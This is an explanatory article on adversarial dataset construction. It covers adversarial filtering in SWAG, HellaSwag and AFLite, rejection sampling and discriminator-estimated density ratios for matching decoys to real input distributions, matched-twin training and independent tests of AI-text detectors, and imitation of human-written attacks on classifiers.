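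Adversarial filtering can only choose among the endings the generator wrote. If all 1,023 of them contain a pattern that the filter model can recognize, every swap replaces one recognizable ending with another, and the filter model's accuracy stops falling. A stronger filter model can expose these patterns, but only a better generator can remove them. If accuracy has stalled well above chance, more iterations are unlikely to help, and the developer's money is better spent on improving the generator.

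### HellaSwag and where scores stand now

Zellers and colleagues used the stronger pair to build HellaSwag, a set of 70,000 questions. Besides video captions, they took passages from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles, and had GPT write endings of one, two or three sentences. BERT's accuracy on the WikiHow questions was 70 to 90 percent before filtering. Filtering lowered it to about 35 percent with one-sentence endings, 40 percent with two and 50 percent with three. Longer endings gave the generator more chances to make a mistake that BERT could detect.

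People also need the generator's mistakes to tell wrong endings from right ones. Before any human checking, BERT scored 25.5 percent on the video captions, which is chance, but people scored only 60 percent. Many of GPT's short endings were reasonable things to happen next, and the filter had selected them because they looked right. On WikiHow, with endings three times as long, BERT scored 41.1 percent and people 93.5 percent. A poor generator leaves telltale flaws that no filter can remove, but a very good one can also spoil this kind of dataset by writing "wrong" answers that aren't wrong. Zellers and colleagues settled on two-sentence endings for WikiHow, and several rounds of human checks raised human accuracy on the captions to 94 percent.

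On the finished test, BERT-Large scored 47.3 percent and people scored 95.6 percent. The best model when SWAG was released fell from 59 percent on SWAG to 33.3 percent on HellaSwag, so the filtering had made the questions hard for models other than the one used as the filter. BERT trained on SWAG scored 34.6 percent on HellaSwag, so what it had learned from SWAG was also of little use on the new questions.

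Zellers and colleagues tried to estimate how long the new test would stay difficult. They built versions of the WikiHow questions with weaker filters and tested BERT-Large on each. Filtering with the style models from SWAG barely lowered its score. When the filter was BERT-Base, which has about a third as many parameters, BERT-Large scored 63 percent, still far below people. This suggested that the test could stay hard for models somewhat larger than its filter. They also extrapolated from the computing time used for existing models and estimated that reaching human accuracy without better algorithms or hardware would take a billion hours on a single graphics card, or over 100,000 years.

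Four years after *HellaSwag* came out, GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 95.3 percent on it, according to LLM Stats' leaderboard. In September 2026, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, measured 95.5 percent for Jev, a commercial model that chooses among options without generating text, and 94.9 percent for Qwen3.8-27B, whose weights anyone can download. Neither model had example questions in its prompt. In the usual format, which includes ten worked examples, the highest score on LLM Reference's *HellaSwag* leaderboard is 96.4 percent. The leaderboard also lists scores as high as 99.1 percent, but those used a different format and aren't comparable.

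HellaSwag therefore no longer separates the leading models. Developers still use it for small models early in training, which have room to improve. *Think Twice* (2026) lists scores of about 75 to 81 percent for small open models that have not been trained as assistants.

The high scores don't settle whether models now have the common sense that HellaSwag was supposed to test. Deußer and colleagues treat results on old English benchmarks with caution, because the questions may have been in the models' training data. The generator's style may also give away the wrong endings, as was suspected with SWAG. GPT's endings from 2019 look crude beside current machine writing, and Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, found that about 68 percent of models' answers stayed the same when the question was removed. Zellers and colleagues had expected something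 like this, and advised that once models beat HellaSwag, researchers should build another dataset in the same format with the best generator and filter then available.

### Filtering a dataset that already exists

The SWAG algorithm needs a reserve of replacements, which most datasets don't have. It also trains a model at every iteration, which takes a lot of computation when the model is as large as BERT. AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, avoids both problems. It starts from a finished dataset and deletes the examples that simple models can easily predict. It was first used in *WinoGrande* (2019), a dataset of sentences with a blank and two words that might fill it. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, then worked out the theory and tested the method on other language datasets and on images.

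AFLite trains a large model once, on a small sample of the data, and then discards the sample. This model converts each remaining example into a list of numbers that represents its content. All later training uses these lists and a linear classifier, which simply adds up weighted numbers and takes little time to train. The filter splits the examples at random many times, trains a linear classifier on one part of each split, and has it predict the labels of the other part. Every example then gets a predictability score:

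p(i) = correct predictions for i while held out / all predictions for i while held out

The filter deletes a batch of the highest-scoring examples that reach a chosen cutoff, then repeats the process on the rest. It stops when too few examples reach the cutoff or when the dataset has shrunk to a minimum size. *Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?* (2023), which applies the method to questions about the order of events, trained 20 linear classifiers and deleted examples with scores above 0.8, meaning those that the classifiers got right more than 80% of the time.

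Le Bras and colleagues wanted to find the subset, of at least a given size, on which the best held-out accuracy is as low as possible. This goal is close to SWAG's definition of an adversarial dataset. Finding the exact subset would mean comparing far too many candidates. Because a subset's expected held-out accuracy is the average of its examples' predictability scores, deleting the highest scorers is a reasonable approximation. It isn't exact because every deletion changes the scores of the remaining examples.

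The filter has to repeat because deleting examples can reverse a cue, as in Gururangan and colleagues' example of the word "no". AFLite's next set of linear classifiers can learn the reversed cue, and the examples that depend on it then become candidates for deletion. Le Bras and colleagues compared AFLite with a version that used one model and deleted everything in a single pass. On SNLI, RoBERTa scored 72.1 percent after the single pass and 62.6 percent after the full procedure, with datasets of the same size.

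These are the main SNLI results, as percentages:

| Data | Training examples | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, hypothesis only | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SNLI | 550,000 | 92.6 | 72.0 | 88.1 |
| Random subset | 92,000 | 88.3 | 70.4 | 88.1 |
| AFLite subset | 92,000 | 62.6 | 48.5 | 77.8 |

RoBERTa's accuracy fell 30 points after filtering but only about four when the researchers deleted the same number of examples at random, so the smaller training set explains little of the drop. The accuracy of the model that saw only the hypothesis also fell sharply, as expected if the filter was removing annotation artifacts. On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, the best model's accuracy fell from 84.4 to 63.5 percent.

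A classifier's score can drop after filtering even if the filter deleted the wrong examples, so Le Bras and colleagues tested AFLite on artificial data, where they knew which examples contained a cue. They arranged points of two classes in concentric rings, which no straight line can separate, and gave 75 percent of the points an extra feature that revealed the class. A linear classifier could then solve the task using that feature. After AFLite removed many of the points with the feature, the linear classifier failed again, but a model that could draw curved boundaries still succeeded.

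Evidence from real data is more mixed. Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa on a milder AFLite selection of 182,000 SNLI examples and tested it on HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which the hypothesis reuses the premise's words without following from it, so the known shortcut of judging by shared words gives the wrong answer. Compared with training on all 550,000 examples, accuracy on the three kinds of pair in HANS rose from 88.4 to 94.1 percent, from 28.2 to 46.3, and from 21.7 to 38.5, though the last figure varied widely between training runs. On seven other categories of test, accuracy changed by less than three points, rising on some and falling on others.

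Deleting data did more harm in the image experiments. On ImageNet-A, a collection of unusually difficult photographs, a model trained on the filtered 40 percent of ImageNet scored 10.4 percent, compared with 8.5 percent for a random 40 percent and 20.6 percent for the full set. Le Bras and colleagues suggest that the language experiments benefited from RoBERTa's earlier training on other text. The image models had no such training, so a developer who starts from scratch should probably keep the easy examples.

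The main objection to AFLite is that it discards ordinary cases along with the artifacts. A predictability score measures only how often the simple models were right, so a contradiction they recognize from the word "nobody" scores as high as one that is obvious to everyone. In ImageNet, the monarch butterfly photographs that the filter kept included one of a cocoon, and the chickadees it kept were in unusual poses. Le Bras and colleagues considered this variety a more accurate test of image recognition, which is fair if the aim is to expose weaknesses. But most photographs of a monarch butterfly show an ordinary butterfly, and a classifier has to get those right too.

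Le Bras and colleagues conceded that the filter may remove genuinely easy examples. Human accuracy on SNLI fell by about ten points after filtering. People presumably weren't relying on artifacts, so the drop suggests that the filter removed other examples too. They suggested that future filters also consider human accuracy before and after filtering. Even that wouldn't control the proportions of the remaining examples, because AFLite doesn't measure how common each kind of input will be when the classifier is in use.

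## How rejection sampling matches decoys to a target distribution

A challenger usually writes some kinds of input far more often than they occur in real use, especially once it has learned which ones fool the classifier. Its decoys then misrepresent how often and where the classifier fails. Rejection sampling corrects this by keeping each candidate with a probability calculated to make the kept ones follow the target distribution. Like adversarial filtering, it needs a surplus of candidates, but it selects them by how common they are in real use, regardless of how hard they are.

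Suppose a classifier looks for threats in messages. In real use, 50 percent of the messages are plain, 30 percent use slang and 20 percent are sarcastic. The classifier gets 2 percent of the plain messages wrong, 10 percent of those with slang and 40 percent of the sarcastic ones. The challenger has learned that sarcasm often fools the classifier, so 20 percent of its messages are plain, 30 percent use slang and 50 percent are sarcastic. Its fooling rate is 0.2 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 40 = 23.4 percent. With the real proportions, the rate would be 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 40 = 12 percent, so the classifier looks about twice as bad as it is. Sarcastic messages make up 85 percent of the challenger's decoys, but would account for only 67 percent of the errors in real use.

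### The acceptance rule

Let p(x) be the probability of an input x under the target distribution and q(x) its probability under the proposal distribution, and let M be the largest value of p(x)/q(x) for any input. Rejection sampling keeps x with probability

a(x) = p(x) / (M q(x))

In practice, the developer draws a random number between 0 and 1 and keeps the candidate if the number is below a(x). The challenger writes x with probability q(x), so the chance that a candidate is x and survives is

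q(x) × p(x) / (M q(x)) = p(x) / M

The challenger's probabilities cancel out, so each input's share of the kept set is proportional to p(x). The overall acceptance rate is the sum of p(x)/M over all inputs, which equals 1/M because the target probabilities sum to 1. On average, the challenger has to write M candidates for each one kept. M should equal the largest ratio of target probability to challenger probability, because a smaller M would push some acceptance probabilities above 1 and a larger M would waste candidates. Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, trace the method to John von Neumann in 1951.

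In the example, M is 2.5:

| Kind of message | Target share p | Challenger share q | p/q | Acceptance probability | Kept, per 1,000 candidates | Decoys among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 1 | 200 | 4 |
| Slang | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.4 | 120 | 12 |
| Sarcastic | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 80 | 32 |

Rejection sampling keeps 400 of the 1,000 candidates, in proportions that match the target distribution, and 48 of those 400 (12 percent) fool the classifier. Each matched decoy therefore takes about 21 candidates, compared with about four for each decoy without matching.

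Matching is wasteful if the developer wants decoys for training. Of the 234 genuine mistakes among the 1,000 candidates, it discarded 186, including 168 sarcastic messages from the classifier's worst blind spot. Matching makes more sense when the developer wants to measure how much a blind spot matters in use. Even then, matching the three shares is enough only if the challenger's sarcastic messages are about as hard to classify as real ones. If they are harder, the fooling rate will still be too high, and the developer would need to compare p and q for individual messages.

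### Two simpler rules that give a different mix

Rejection sampling thins out an overrepresented kind of message without eliminating it. Keeping every candidate whose ratio p/q is above a cut-off is simpler, but no cut-off gives the right mix. A cut-off below 0.4 removes nothing. One between 0.4 and 1 keeps all the plain and slang messages but removes every sarcastic one, because the challenger wrote too many of them, and the fooling rate falls to 6.8 percent. A cut-off between 1 and 2.5 leaves only plain messages.

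The other simple rule is to discard every candidate that fails to fool the classifier. Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2023), in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*, call this rejection sampling too, and they attribute their 100 percent success rate against one digit classifier to it. The name is technically defensible because the remaining candidates follow a definite distribution, which is the challenger's output restricted to its successes. But that distribution keeps all the challenger's biases. In the message example, the rule would produce a set with a fooling rate of 100 percent in which 85 percent of the messages are sarcastic. That set could be useful for training, but it provides no information about how often the classifier fails.

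### Estimating the ratio with a discriminator

Real messages don't fall into three kinds with known shares, and nobody can write down p(x) for a whole message. A developer usually has only a sample of real inputs and a sample of the challenger's output. These samples are enough to estimate the ratio, because a model trained to tell them apart implicitly learns it.

The developer trains a discriminator on equal numbers of target and challenger inputs to estimate the probability D(x) that an input came from the target sample. A perfect discriminator would give

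D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

Dividing D(x) by 1 − D(x) gives p(x)/q(x). Most discriminators compute a raw score called a logit before they convert it into a probability, and the logit is the natural logarithm of D(x)/(1 − D(x)). The ratio is therefore the exponential of the logit:

p(x)/q(x) = e^logit(x)

For a plain message, the perfect discriminator would output 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. The logit of that output is 0.92, and e^0.92 is 2.5, as in the table. The acceptance probability becomes e^(logit(x) − L), where L is the largest logit for any input. If the two training samples differ in size, every ratio and M are off by the same factor, which cancels.

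The discriminator is easy to confuse with the classifier under test, which predicts whether a message is a threat. The discriminator predicts whether a message came from real use or from the challenger, so training it requires no threat labels. The discriminator can classify a message as real while the classifier misclassifies it, and matched decoys should ideally produce both results.

The discriminator should be trained on all of the challenger's messages, including those the classifier gets right. If the developer first discards the messages that fail to fool the classifier and then matches the rest to the real messages, the decoys will be 50 percent plain, 30 percent slang and 20 percent sarcastic. That mix doesn't match the classifier's errors on real messages, of which only 8 percent are on plain messages and 67 percent are on sarcastic ones.

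### Discriminator Rejection Sampling

*Discriminator Rejection Sampling* (Azadi, Olsson and colleagues, 2018) applied this idea to images from generative adversarial networks, reusing the discriminator from training. The goal was to improve the images, not to test a classifier, but the same procedure can be applied to a challenger's output.

Their method starts with a burn-in phase, in which the generator produces 10,000 samples and the largest logit among them becomes the estimate of L. If a later sample has a larger logit, that logit becomes the new estimate. Samples accepted before an update were slightly too likely to be accepted, but Azadi and colleagues found that such updates were rare and small.

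With the plain acceptance rule, 98.9 percent of 20,000 generated images had an acceptance probability below one in 10,000. Azadi and colleagues therefore added a correction, γ (gamma), which multiplies each sample's odds of acceptance (the probability of keeping it divided by the probability of rejecting it) by e^(−γ), so a negative γ raises the acceptance rate. In practice, they set γ for each batch so that a sample at a chosen percentile had an even chance of acceptance.

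The correction keeps more candidates, but the kept set no longer matches the target distribution exactly. In the message example, a γ of −0.69 doubles the odds of acceptance. The acceptance probabilities become 1, 0.57 and 0.28, and the method keeps 51 percent of the candidates instead of 40. Sarcastic messages then make up 27 percent of the kept set instead of 20, and the fooling rate is 15 percent instead of 12.

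Azadi and colleagues first tested the method on points from 25 bell-shaped clusters arranged in a grid. They counted a generated point as good if it lay within four standard deviations of a cluster's center. The method raised the share of good points from 70 to 90 percent, and the average number of clusters reached stayed at 24.8. With a hard cut-off that kept the same share of points, the method reached only 20 clusters, and with a less thoroughly trained discriminator it reached only 4.

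On ImageNet, the researchers applied the method to their improved version of a leading generator of the day. The Inception Score, which is higher when a standard image classifier recognizes the images confidently and they cover many classes, rose from 62.36 to 76.08. The Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the features of generated and real images, fell from 14.79 to 13.57 (13.75 in the paper's abstract), and lower is better. The original discriminator's scores didn't translate into probabilities, so the researchers had to add a layer and train it on 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images.

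These results show that the accepted samples were better, but are weaker evidence that the proportions were right. A cluster counted as reached if a single good point landed in it, so a method could put almost all its points in a few clusters and still score well. In *Metropolis-Hastings Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018), Turner, Hung and colleagues measured how evenly the points were spread over the same kind of grid. By that measure, their method was on average five times better than Discriminator Rejection Sampling.

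Their method does not need M, so it avoids estimating the largest ratio p/q, which a limited burn-in can easily miss. It holds one sample x, draws another sample x′, and switches to x′ with probability r(x′)/r(x), or always if that exceeds 1, where r is the estimated ratio p/q. After many draws, often 640, it outputs the sample it holds.

Verine, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Budgeted Rejection Sampling for Generative Models*, kept rejection sampling but replaced γ with a simpler correction. They multiply every acceptance probability by the same constant and cap the results at 1, choosing the constant so that the method keeps the share of candidates the developer wants. They proved that no other acceptance rule that keeps the same share gets closer to the target, by any of a broad family of distance measures. If the developer in the message example wants to keep half the candidates,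 the constant is 1.5 and the acceptance probabilities are 1, 0.6 and 0.24. The kept set is 40 percent plain, 36 percent slang and 24 percent sarcastic, with a fooling rate of 14 percent.

On the grid of clusters, when about 40 percent of points were kept, 92.5 percent of those points were good under this rule and 89.9 percent under Discriminator Rejection Sampling. The rule also improved a diffusion model, a newer kind of image generator. Its Fréchet Inception Distance fell from 1.97 to 1.58 when the rule kept half the images and to 1.57 when it kept a quarter, so rejecting more than half added little benefit.

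### Where the method breaks down

Rejection sampling can only select from the challenger's inputs, so it can't add a kind that the challenger never writes, for which the ratio p/q would be infinite. Kinds that the challenger very rarely writes cause similar trouble. In a one-dimensional example by Turner and colleagues, the target had four peaks and the generator almost entirely missed one. Discriminator Rejection Sampling with γ missed that peak too. Without γ, it came much closer to the target but needed many draws for each accepted sample.

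The burn-in phase may not reveal such a gap, because it uses only the challenger's output. Real inputs are more informative, since a discriminator should give very high logits to the kinds that the challenger never writes. *Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics* (2026) similarly recommends plotting the estimated log ratios for samples from both distributions. Extreme values suggest that the distributions barely overlap.

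Acceptance rates also fall quickly as inputs become more complex. Suppose messages differ in ten independent features, and the largest ratio for each is 2.5, as in the example. The ratios multiply, so M is 2.5^10, or about 9,500. If 12 percent of matched messages fooled the classifier, the challenger would have to write about 79,000 candidates for every matched decoy. *PAC Learning to Sample* (Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis, 2026), a theoretical study of learning to generate, describes this problem even for a learner that has already learned which outputs are acceptable. If those are an exponentially small share of all possible outputs, finding one by rejection takes too long.

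Block and Polyanskiy studied how many fewer candidates are needed when the match only has to be approximate. They measured the difference between the distributions by KL divergence, the average of log(p/q) over inputs from the target, which is about 0.27 in the message example. They found that the number of candidates needed can grow exponentially with this divergence divided by the permitted error. They also showed that rejection sampling is close to optimal in the worst case, so a better way to select from the same candidates wouldn't help much. The remaining option is to use a challenger whose output is closer to the target.

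The estimated ratio can also be wrong, because a discriminator can rank inputs correctly and still give poor probabilities. Suppose it outputs 0.9 for plain messages, where the correct value is 0.71, and is right about the others. The ranking and the AUC stay the same, but the estimated ratio for plain messages is now 9 instead of 2.5, and M rises with it. Plain messages then make up 78 percent of the kept set, and the measured fooling rate is 6.3 percent, about half the true figure.

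Turner and colleagues found that raw discriminators were badly miscalibrated, meaning their probabilities didn't match actual frequencies. The test statistic for calibration should have stayed within about 3.35 of zero, but for one image model it ranged from −77.57 to 48.98 during training. To correct this, they set aside some data, such as 10 percent of the training set, and used it to fit a function that converts the discriminator's scores into accurate probabilities. The statistic then stayed between −2.91 and 3.60. Discriminator Rejection Sampling also got better Inception Scores with the recalibrated discriminator.

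Recalibration may not be enough when the distributions are far apart. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, found that estimates from a discriminator often became severely inaccurate once the KL divergence exceeded about 20. The samples are then so easy to tell apart that a discriminator can be almost perfectly accurate and still estimate the ratio poorly. In a simple test, exponentially more data reduced the error only linearly. *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) reports noticeably inaccurate estimates even at a KL divergence of 9, between two round clouds of points in the plane.

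Rhodes and colleagues proposed a chain of intermediate datasets that gradually turn one distribution into the other. A discriminator estimates the ratio between each neighboring pair, and the product of these estimates gives the overall ratio. This estimate was much more accurate, but it wouldn't make rejection sampling practical. The largest log ratio can't be smaller than the average, so at a divergence of 20, M is at least e^20 and rejection sampling would keep at most one candidate in 485 million.

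### Weighting candidates instead of discarding them

Importance weighting corrects the proportions without throwing anything away. Each candidate counts in proportion to its ratio p/q, so in the example a plain message counts 2.5 times, a slang message once and a sarcastic message 0.4 times. The weighted fooling rate is

0.2 × 2.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 40 = 12 percent

Weighting gives the same answer as rejection sampling, but it is more precise and doesn't require M. With 1,000 candidates, the weighted estimate has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points for the 400 messages that rejection sampling keeps. Part of the advantage comes from the challenger's bias toward sarcasm, which provides more data on the messages where most of the errors occur. If the developer only needs the fooling rate, weighting is the better choice here.

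Weighting becomes unreliable when a few ratios are very large, because a handful of candidates then determines the result. It also doesn't produce a set of examples that someone can read or publish as a test. Importance resampling produces such a set by drawing candidates from the pool with probabilities proportional to their weights. But according to *A Theoretical Framework for Modular Learning of Robust Generative Models* (2026), its guarantees hold only as the pool grows, whereas rejection sampling is exact if the developer knows an upper bound on the ratio.

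That work also describes a case where the bound is known in advance. The proposal distribution draws from several models equally often, and the target is a mixture of the same models, with weights that can vary by input but never exceed 1. The ratio therefore can't exceed the number of models, so with five models the method can safely use M = 5 and keep a fifth of the candidates.

### Text, and the choice of target

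Most of these experiments used images or artificial data, and there is less evidence for text. In *Language GANs Falling Short*, Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018) compared ways of trading the quality of generated text against its variety. They tried rejection sampling with scores from a discriminator and reported in one sentence, without figures, that it gave no additional insights. This is weak evidence against the method, since they were not trying to match a target distribution and their text generators were primitive by current standards. They also tried rejecting every sentence whose probability under the generator fell below a cut-off, and sampling became exponentially slower as they raised the cut-off.

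Better evidence comes from Xie, Santurkar and colleagues (2023). In *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling*, they selected training documents for language models from a huge collection to resemble a smaller target set. Estimating p/q for whole documents is often infeasible, so they reduced each document to counts of its words and two-word sequences, sorted into 10,000 groups. They estimated how often each group occurs in the two collections, used these frequencies to weight each document, and sampled documents according to those weights. The method selected 100 million documents in 4.5 hours.

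Xie and colleagues then continued training RoBERTa on the selected text and tested it on eight tasks. Weights from two kinds of discriminator gave average F1 scores of 83.15 and 83.19, better than randomly chosen text (82.58) but slightly worse than weights from word counts (83.76). A hard cut-off that took the top-scoring documents reached 83.65, almost as good as the best result. They suggest that variety may matter less when the target is a narrow subject area. That may not hold when a developer is looking for blind spots, since a cut-off can remove a whole kind of input.

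Word counts make the ratios easier to estimate by leaving out most of a message's meaning. A polite threat and a polite request may use nearly the same words, so matching on word counts could get their proportions badly wrong. *Investigating the Impact of Data Selection Strategies on Language Model Performance* (2025) proposes adding features from a neural network to capture more of the context. This would bring back some of the difficulty of estimating ratios for complex inputs.

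All these methods treat the target sample as correct. When Xie and colleagues selected text for one task and tested the model on another, the worst pairings lowered the F1 score by an average of 6 percent. The danger is greater when the goal is to find blind spots. If the sample of real messages contains no sarcasm, because it is small or because people have only just started using sarcasm to get past the filter, the discriminator will learn that sarcastic messages come only from the challenger. Rejection sampling will then discard nearly all of them, and the results won't show the blind spot. A developer can guard against this by reading some of the rejected decoys.

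## How decoys are made to imitate real examples

Rejection sampling is wasteful when a challenger's output is far from real inputs, so it helps if the challenger starts closer to them. Developers usually build each decoy from a real example or give the challenger real examples to copy.

Decoys need to resemble real examples because any unintended difference between the two can become an annotation artifact. Suppose the threats in a training set are real messages of about 15 words, while the harmless decoys are written by a language model, run to 60 words and never contain a typo. A classifier can separate the two by length or spelling, and may then miss a long, well-spelled threat.

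Detectors of AI-written text are a useful example because researchers have tried most of the techniques on them. Here, a decoy is a machine-written passage that passes as human, and a hard negative is a human passage that the detector flags as machine-written.

### Continuing a real opening

In *Real or Fake?*, Bakhtin, Gross and colleagues (2019) took 160-token passages from novels, news stories and Wikipedia. They kept the first 120 or 140 tokens of each and had a language model write the rest. A second model, which wrote from right to left, supplied new openings for real endings. The original and altered passages had the same length and shared most of their text, so the classifier had to judge them by the 20 or 40 tokens that differed.

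The main classifier was right 91.7 percent of the time on novels, 88.4 percent on news and 76.4 percent on Wikipedia, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It also worked fairly well on text from a generator with a different design. When trained on Wikipedia passages completed by a transformer, the design behind most current language models, it scored 87.9 percent on transformer completions and 86.5 percent on completions from a convolutional network, an older design. When trained on the convolutional network's completions, it scored 92.9 percent on that network's text and 81.2 percent on the transformer's. The transformer's completions were harder to spot, and training on them transferred better.

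A change of subject matter lowered scores more. A classifier trained on novels scored 63.5 percent on news and 59.1 percent on Wikipedia. Training on all three collections raised these scores to 88.5 and 80.9 percent and hardly changed the score on novels. Against OpenAI's GPT-2, which was trained on other web pages, this classifier scored 82.2 percent on the smallest version and 73.8 percent on the next size up.

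The classifier also rated randomly generated text as more human than real text. Bakhtin and colleagues concluded that it had learned the regularities of generated text, which are easier to learn than those of real text. It therefore classified text as human if its training generator would not have produced it, even if the text came from another, sufficiently different generator.

### Matched twins

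A matched twin is a completely new text with the same topic and about the same length as a real one. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes how Pangram Labs, which sells a detector, produces them. For a review, the prompt gives a language model the business's name, the star rating and the word count. For an essay, the model first suggests a title for the real essay, then writes a new essay with that title. Some prompts also include the real opening sentences, which pushes the model toward the original's style. Filters remove giveaways such as "Sure, here is an essay".

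Emi and Spero combined the twins with a search for hard negatives:

1. Train a classifier on about 360,000 examples, made up of human documents and their twins.
2. Run it on a pool of about 28 million human documents and sample up to 10,000 false positives from each kind of writing.
3. Write a twin for each false positive, and add both to the training set.
4. Retrain, and repeat as long as the classifier improves.

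Adding more documents at random had stopped improving accuracy, which never rose above 98 percent even with a million examples. Most documents were probably too easy for the classifier to learn anything from. The machine-written twins in the third step keep the search from creating a new cue. If the classifier wrongly flags many formal restaurant reviews and the developers add only those, it can learn that formal restaurant reviews are always written by humans. With the twins, it also trains on formal reviews written by a machine.

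On 4 million human documents kept out of the search, the false-positive rate fell from 2.29 to 0.02 percent. Email was absent from training, and the technical report gives its false-positive rate after the search as 0.8 percent in one place and zero in another. At a threshold that flagged 1 percent of human writing, the detector caught at least 99.6 percent of the text from seven open models it had not seen. All these figures come from the company, and its main benchmark used prompts much like those behind its training twins.

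### Independent tests of the detectors

Other researchers have mostly confirmed Pangram's low false-positive rate. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors and an open one. According to Chicago Booth, their business school, they used about 2,000 human passages in six genres, along with AI versions that four language models wrote from prompts designed to elicit similar text. Pangram was the only detector that could keep false positives to 0.5 percent without losing accuracy. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that neither Pangram nor its competitor GPTZero made any errors on 200 human texts or on text from three recent models.

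The research group Epoch AI made the task harder by giving the generators examples to imitate. It collected 495 passages, all from before 2022, by 99 established authors. It then showed three leading models of mid-2026 five passages by one author at a time, and each model wrote a new piece in that author's style. For comparison, the same model also wrote about the same topic from a prompt of a few words.

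| Text | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, wrongly flagged | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| AI from a short prompt, missed | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| AI imitating an author, missed | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| AI imitating a scientist, missed | 25% | 24% | 29% |

Five examples were enough to make a nearly perfect detector miss a tenth of the text. Some of those misses were verdicts of "Mixed". If Epoch AI had counted these as detections, Pangram's miss rate would have been 6 percent. The first row shows no errors in 495 passages, but the true error rate could still be about 0.6 percent, so the test cannot confirm the company's figure of 0.02 percent.

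Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026), in *SnapJudge*, made decoys that were closer to real examples by giving a model the entire source file of a scientific paper with one passage missing and asking for that passage in the paper's style. Using its own labels, the detector Pangram caught 80 percent of the ordinary prose that leading models wrote this way, but only 36 percent of the mathematical proofs. When Huang and colleagues moved the threshold so that Pangram flagged 0.1 percent of the human passages, it caught 87.5 percent of the proofs. Its scores therefore separated most of the machine-written proofs from human ones, and much of the failure came from a threshold that didn't suit mathematics.

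Recent writing is harder to use as a test because nobody knows which of it is human. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, found that neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of 306 abstracts published from 2013 to 2015. Of 336 abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 14.9 percent and GPTZero 8.9 percent. Pangram's rate was 26.6 percent in theology and 2.1 percent in chemistry. Karr and colleagues link the gap to long and academic words, which were associated with higher scores. But neither detector flagged any of the older theology abstracts, so theologians' greater use of AI may explain at least part of the gap.

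The rates also depend on what counts as a flag. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very few false positives on essays from before ChatGPT when only the label "AI" counts. GPTZero's false positive rate is about ten times as high when "mixed" labels and its less confident verdicts also count.

New generators cause trouble of the kind that Bakhtin and colleagues' random text suggested:

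- In *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026), detectors trained on text from other OpenAI models generally struggled with o4-mini and GPT-5. A detector trained on text from all of them did very well on each.
- The detector in *Relational Over-Regularization* (2026) was 89 and 92 percent accurate on two generators it had not seen, but 69 percent accurate on GPT-5, where it missed 62 percent of the machine-written documents. Adding GPT-5 to its training data helped without fully solving the problem.
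- *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) compares two classifiers trained on different datasets. One missed 0.4 percent of text from Gemini 3 Pro but failed on GPT-5.2. The other did well on GPT-5.2 and missed 18 percent of the Gemini text.

Huang and colleagues found smaller losses. They trained their own detectors on twins from 15 models, then held out four of the models one at a time. A detector that read the papers' source code lost 11 points on proofs by the held-out model, and one that read images of the printed page lost 7. They suspect that the source-code detector relied partly on markup habits that don't show in print, such as which of two equivalent codes a model uses to begin a formula.

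Text from newer generators can still be detected, however. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) tested general-purpose language models as detectors. Text from the newest generators was the hardest to classify, but the best detector, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, still averaged 99.2 percent accuracy.

### Copying attacks that people have made

The techniques so far imitate ordinary text, but a challenger can also imitate decoys written by people, as in the question-answering work by Bartolo and colleagues. Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023) asked in *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it* whether imitations of past human attacks would protect a classifier against later ones.

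The experiments used Adversarial NLI, which Nie and colleagues had collected in three rounds. The generator was trained on only the first round, about 17,000 examples. In the simpler version, called direct imitation, it took a premise and a label and wrote a new hypothesis in the style of the human attackers. The second version added a small classifier that nudged each word toward the intended label, whereas ALICE steers text toward the wrong one. The generator was no better at the task than the classifier under attack, so any gain had to come from the imitation rather than from a stronger model's knowledge.

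The table gives the classifier's accuracy on each round of human attacks. Guessing among the three labels would give about 33 percent.

| Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data and human attacks from round 1 | 44.1% | 32.5% | 29.4% |
| The same, plus word substitutions by TextFooler | 24.1% | 27.9% | 30.3% |
| The same, plus direct imitations | 48.2% | 39.1% | 40.2% |
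| The same, plus steered imitations | 50.1% | 43.4% | 39.9% |

The imitations raised accuracy on the two later rounds by 7 to 11 points. TextFooler, which swaps an example's most influential words for near-synonyms, mostly lowered accuracy. When the steered version of the generator imitated ordinary examples instead of attacks, accuracy reached only about 34 percent on every round. About 1,000 human attacks were enough for direct imitation to clearly improve accuracy on both later rounds.

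The benefits were smaller on a hate-speech dataset. Steered imitations of second-round attacks raised the AUC from 0.78 to 0.80 on the third round and from 0.77 to 0.79 on the fourth, both gains within the variation between training runs. Sinha and colleagues also did not let people attack the improved classifiers. The later rounds were fixed sets of attacks that people had written against other models, so the results show that imitation helps against attacks of a similar style, but not how well the classifiers would perform once attackers adapted to them.

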